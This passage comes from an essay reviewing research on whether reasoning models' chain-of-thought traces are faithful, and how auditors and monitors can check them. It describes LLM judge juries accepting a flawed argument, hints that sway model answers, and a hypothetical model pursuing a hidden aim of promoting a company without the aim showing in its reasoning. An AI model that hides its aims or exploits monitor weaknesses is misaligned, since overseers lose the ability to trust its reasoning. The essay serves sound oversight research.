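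In the strangest case, a problem about the price of 16 glasses, the model has a total of $64 after 17 sentences and writes "Wait, is that right?" Deleting the opening words of the trace, "Okay, let's see", makes it start to state the total instead. Most participants picked a calculation, and they could not have found the right option by logic. An auditor might still want to know that a model's decision to check its work can depend on a filler phrase.

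So Levy and colleagues mostly measured sensitivity to the exact text, which includes reliance on reasons but is much broader. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found this sensitivity in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They interrupted the traces of nine open models and had another model reword everything written so far without changing its content. The models were usually robust to interruptions, but rewording made them express less doubt and lowered their accuracy.

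The deletion test may exaggerate a step's influence. When two next sentences are almost equally probable, a trivial edit can switch the model from one to the other, and the test gives this switch the same weight as one that the deletion made almost inevitable. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) recommend sampling many continuations instead. In decision-making tasks, they found that artificial edits to a trace had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. They also found that models tend to write important planning statements again after they are removed, which a test of only the next sentence would miss.

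An auditor could test reliance on the 60 metres more directly by changing the figure to 70 and seeing whether the model uses it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did something similar with chains of two to six made-up facts, where the model writes each intermediate result as a numbered step. They replaced the model's internal activations at one written step with activations from a run in which that step had a different result. In Qwen3-4B, the final answer switched to the one implied by the replacement 77 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when they replaced activations at a random position.

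In these chains, the step a reader would call the premise usually determined the answer. The task is close to a best case because the format is fixed and each step has one job. Even so, the figure for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was only 55 per cent overall, and 30 per cent on the longest chains. Editing the text instead of the activations raised the figure for Qwen3-4B to 88 per cent, so tests that only edit text may overstate how much a model relies on its steps.

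### Masking attention

Researchers can also block a model's access to a sentence without deleting it. Attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, switch off all attention to one sentence and measure how much this changes the model's predictions for the words of each later sentence. The influence of sentence $i$ on sentence $j$ is

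$$I(i, j) = \frac{1}{|s_j|} \sum_{k \in s_j} \log D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_k^{\neg i} \,\|\, p_k\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the model's normal set of probabilities for word $k$, $p_k^{\neg i}$ is the set with sentence $i$ blocked, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are.

Lee and colleagues calculated these scores for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics and science questions, then checked whether high scores picked out the pairs of steps that ReasoningFlow links. The scores predicted the links better than random choice, but for both models and both sets of questions, they did no better than a rule that always picks the nearest earlier steps.

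One reading is that the written links misdescribe the model's process. Of 30 pairs of steps the team inspected that had extremely high scores but no link in the graph, only seven were labelling mistakes, which supports this reading. But the other 23 included pairs connected through an intermediate step, and those hardly contradict the text. In the lorry trace, for example, the model could use the two trips a day directly when it works out the final total, although the graph connects that figure to the final total through the daily total.

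Alternatively, masking may be too noisy to settle the matter. Bogdan and colleagues compared their masking scores with a measure based on resampling, and the average correlation was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They regard this as substantial because the two methods measure partly different things. But a score that correlates this weakly with another causal measure could easily fail to match the written links even if the text were accurate. Neighbouring sentences also share vocabulary and grammar, so masking one will disturb the wording of the next whether or not it supplies a reason. In addition, a language model drew the written links and made some mistakes.

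Noise probably explains much of this particular result, but better measurements also find a mismatch. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small Qwen3 models 50 times from each point in a trace and counted how often they reached the original answer. A step's importance, or advantage, is the change it makes:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the chance of reaching that answer from the text so far, and $Q(s, a)$ is the chance after step $a$ is added. In one geometry trace, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" left the chance unchanged. A later, very similar doubt, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent.

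The team then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. Even the best model scored only about one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on traces with wrong answers, but only 10 to 20 per cent on traces with right answers. Nobody tried this version of the test on people.

Du and colleagues also explain that a step may be necessary to the argument and yet have no advantage, because the model would have written it anyway. In the lorry trace, the argument needs the step "two lorries: 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 a day". But any competent model will do that sum once it has written about the repair, so writing the sum down barely changes the chance of answering "no". Writing about the repair could change that chance a great deal. An argument graph and a map of influence should therefore differ even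 for a trace that records the model's reasoning perfectly, and a mismatch doesn't by itself show that the trace is unfaithful.

### Does it matter where an argument came from?

These results bear on a dispute about what a reconstructed argument is good for. On one side, Levy and colleagues hold that researchers should investigate reasoning text as an artifact rather than take it at face value. A sequel, *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), describes the text as stored computational state, closer to a calculator's memory than to a narrative. If this is right, a reconstruction could mislead readers further. "Three sprints, three times a week, 60 metres each, so 540" is a correct argument, but it leaves out the sentence that steered the model and still looks like an account of how the model reached 540.

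The opposing view is that an argument should be judged on its merits, and that rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. A proof that began as a lucky guess is still a proof. Likewise, a manager who has checked the number of lorries, the loads and the repair knows that 900 boxes won't leave by Friday, however the model reached that conclusion.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, a position paper from November, argue that both sides need their own evidence. They separate four properties:

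- **visibility**, whether anyone can see the trace;
- **mechanistic faithfulness**, whether the trace reflects the computation;
- **localizability**, whether researchers can pin the behaviour to a compact part of the model;
- **monitorability**, whether a given monitor can detect what it is looking for.

The main example comes from computer security. A model had to decide whether a piece of code was vulnerable, and concluded that an attacker could hide null characters in a string. The function that measures the string would then stop early, so the program would set aside too little memory and copying the string would overflow it. Three language models acting as a jury saw the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, and unanimously accepted this analysis. Two people rejected it. In C, a null character marks the end of a string, so the copying functions stop at the same place as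 the measuring function and don't copy the uncounted characters after it.

An auditor can see this mistake without knowing what happened inside the model. The argument depends on an unstated premise, that copying continues past the null character, and anyone who knows the language can reject that premise once it is written out. Li and colleagues say that comparing an analysis with a reference answer doesn't depend on whether the trace is faithful. But someone competent still has to judge the argument's merits, and a coherent story fooled three judges who had everything they needed.

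The wider results support the same conclusion. Across three reasoning models, people considered 34 of the security analyses incorrect, and the jury labelled only four of those incorrect. However, the team deliberately chose cases that overrepresent a monitor's errors, so juries should do better on ordinary ones. The evidence that the traces were faithful is also weak. Suppressing an internal signal linked to spotting vulnerabilities changed 15 of 59 verdicts, but suppressing random signals changed between 5 and 11. The study is therefore better evidence that monitors can fail with full information than that they fail on faithful traces.

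In the team's other study, a false hint that a professor favoured a wrong option often changed a model's answer. A monitor correctly classified all 22 test cases as changed or unchanged, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Seven attempts to find where in the model the hint took effect failed. The monitor's success therefore doesn't show that the trace helped or that it was faithful.

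The team wants anyone who makes a claim about oversight to list the links the claim relies on, from model to trace, from trace to answer, and from both to the monitor. They want each link labeled as supported, unsupported or assumed. A reconstruction tool would add two more links, from the trace to the reconstruction and from the reconstruction to the reader's verdict. Good evidence for these two would still leave the link from model to trace untested.

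### Support, cause and aim again

The second view is mostly right for an auditor who wants to know whether the reasoning supports the answer. A participant who chose the restatement containing the 60 metres failed the deletion test but had found the sentence this auditor needs.

The origin of an argument can still matter when the argument falls short of proof. "No replacement lorry seems to be available" is only as reliable as the search behind it. If the manager's hint had led the model to settle on "no", it might have stopped looking for ways to reach "yes", and every premise it wrote down could still be true. An auditor who suspects this should look for relevant evidence that is missing from the trace.

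An auditor can't learn what produced the answer by reading a reconstruction, however clear it is. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 anecdotes and asked whether the author of each was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 per cent of the traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the chance of the final answer. With a hint towards one verdict, only 15 per cent did, because the answer was usually settled before the reasoning began. A reconstruction could turn any of the remaining traces into a tidy argument, and the reader couldn't tell that no step had clearly changed the chance of the answer. Finding out which steps did takes access to the model and many reruns. Without them, a tool should present its output as an argument for the answer, not as the model's reason for giving it.

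Neither view deals well with a model's aims. A reconstruction based on merits would leave out the sentence in the lorry trace where the model says it wants to promote a haulage company. A deletion test would probably find that the sentence had no effect, since the arithmetic gives "no" with or without it. An overseer who has seen the sentence can check whether the aim matters by changing the facts. If the third lorry is back before Thursday, the right answer is "yes", and a model that still argues for "no" was probably not being guided by the arithmetic. The same test is worth running when the trace contains no such sentence, because a model can pursue an aim without writing it down.
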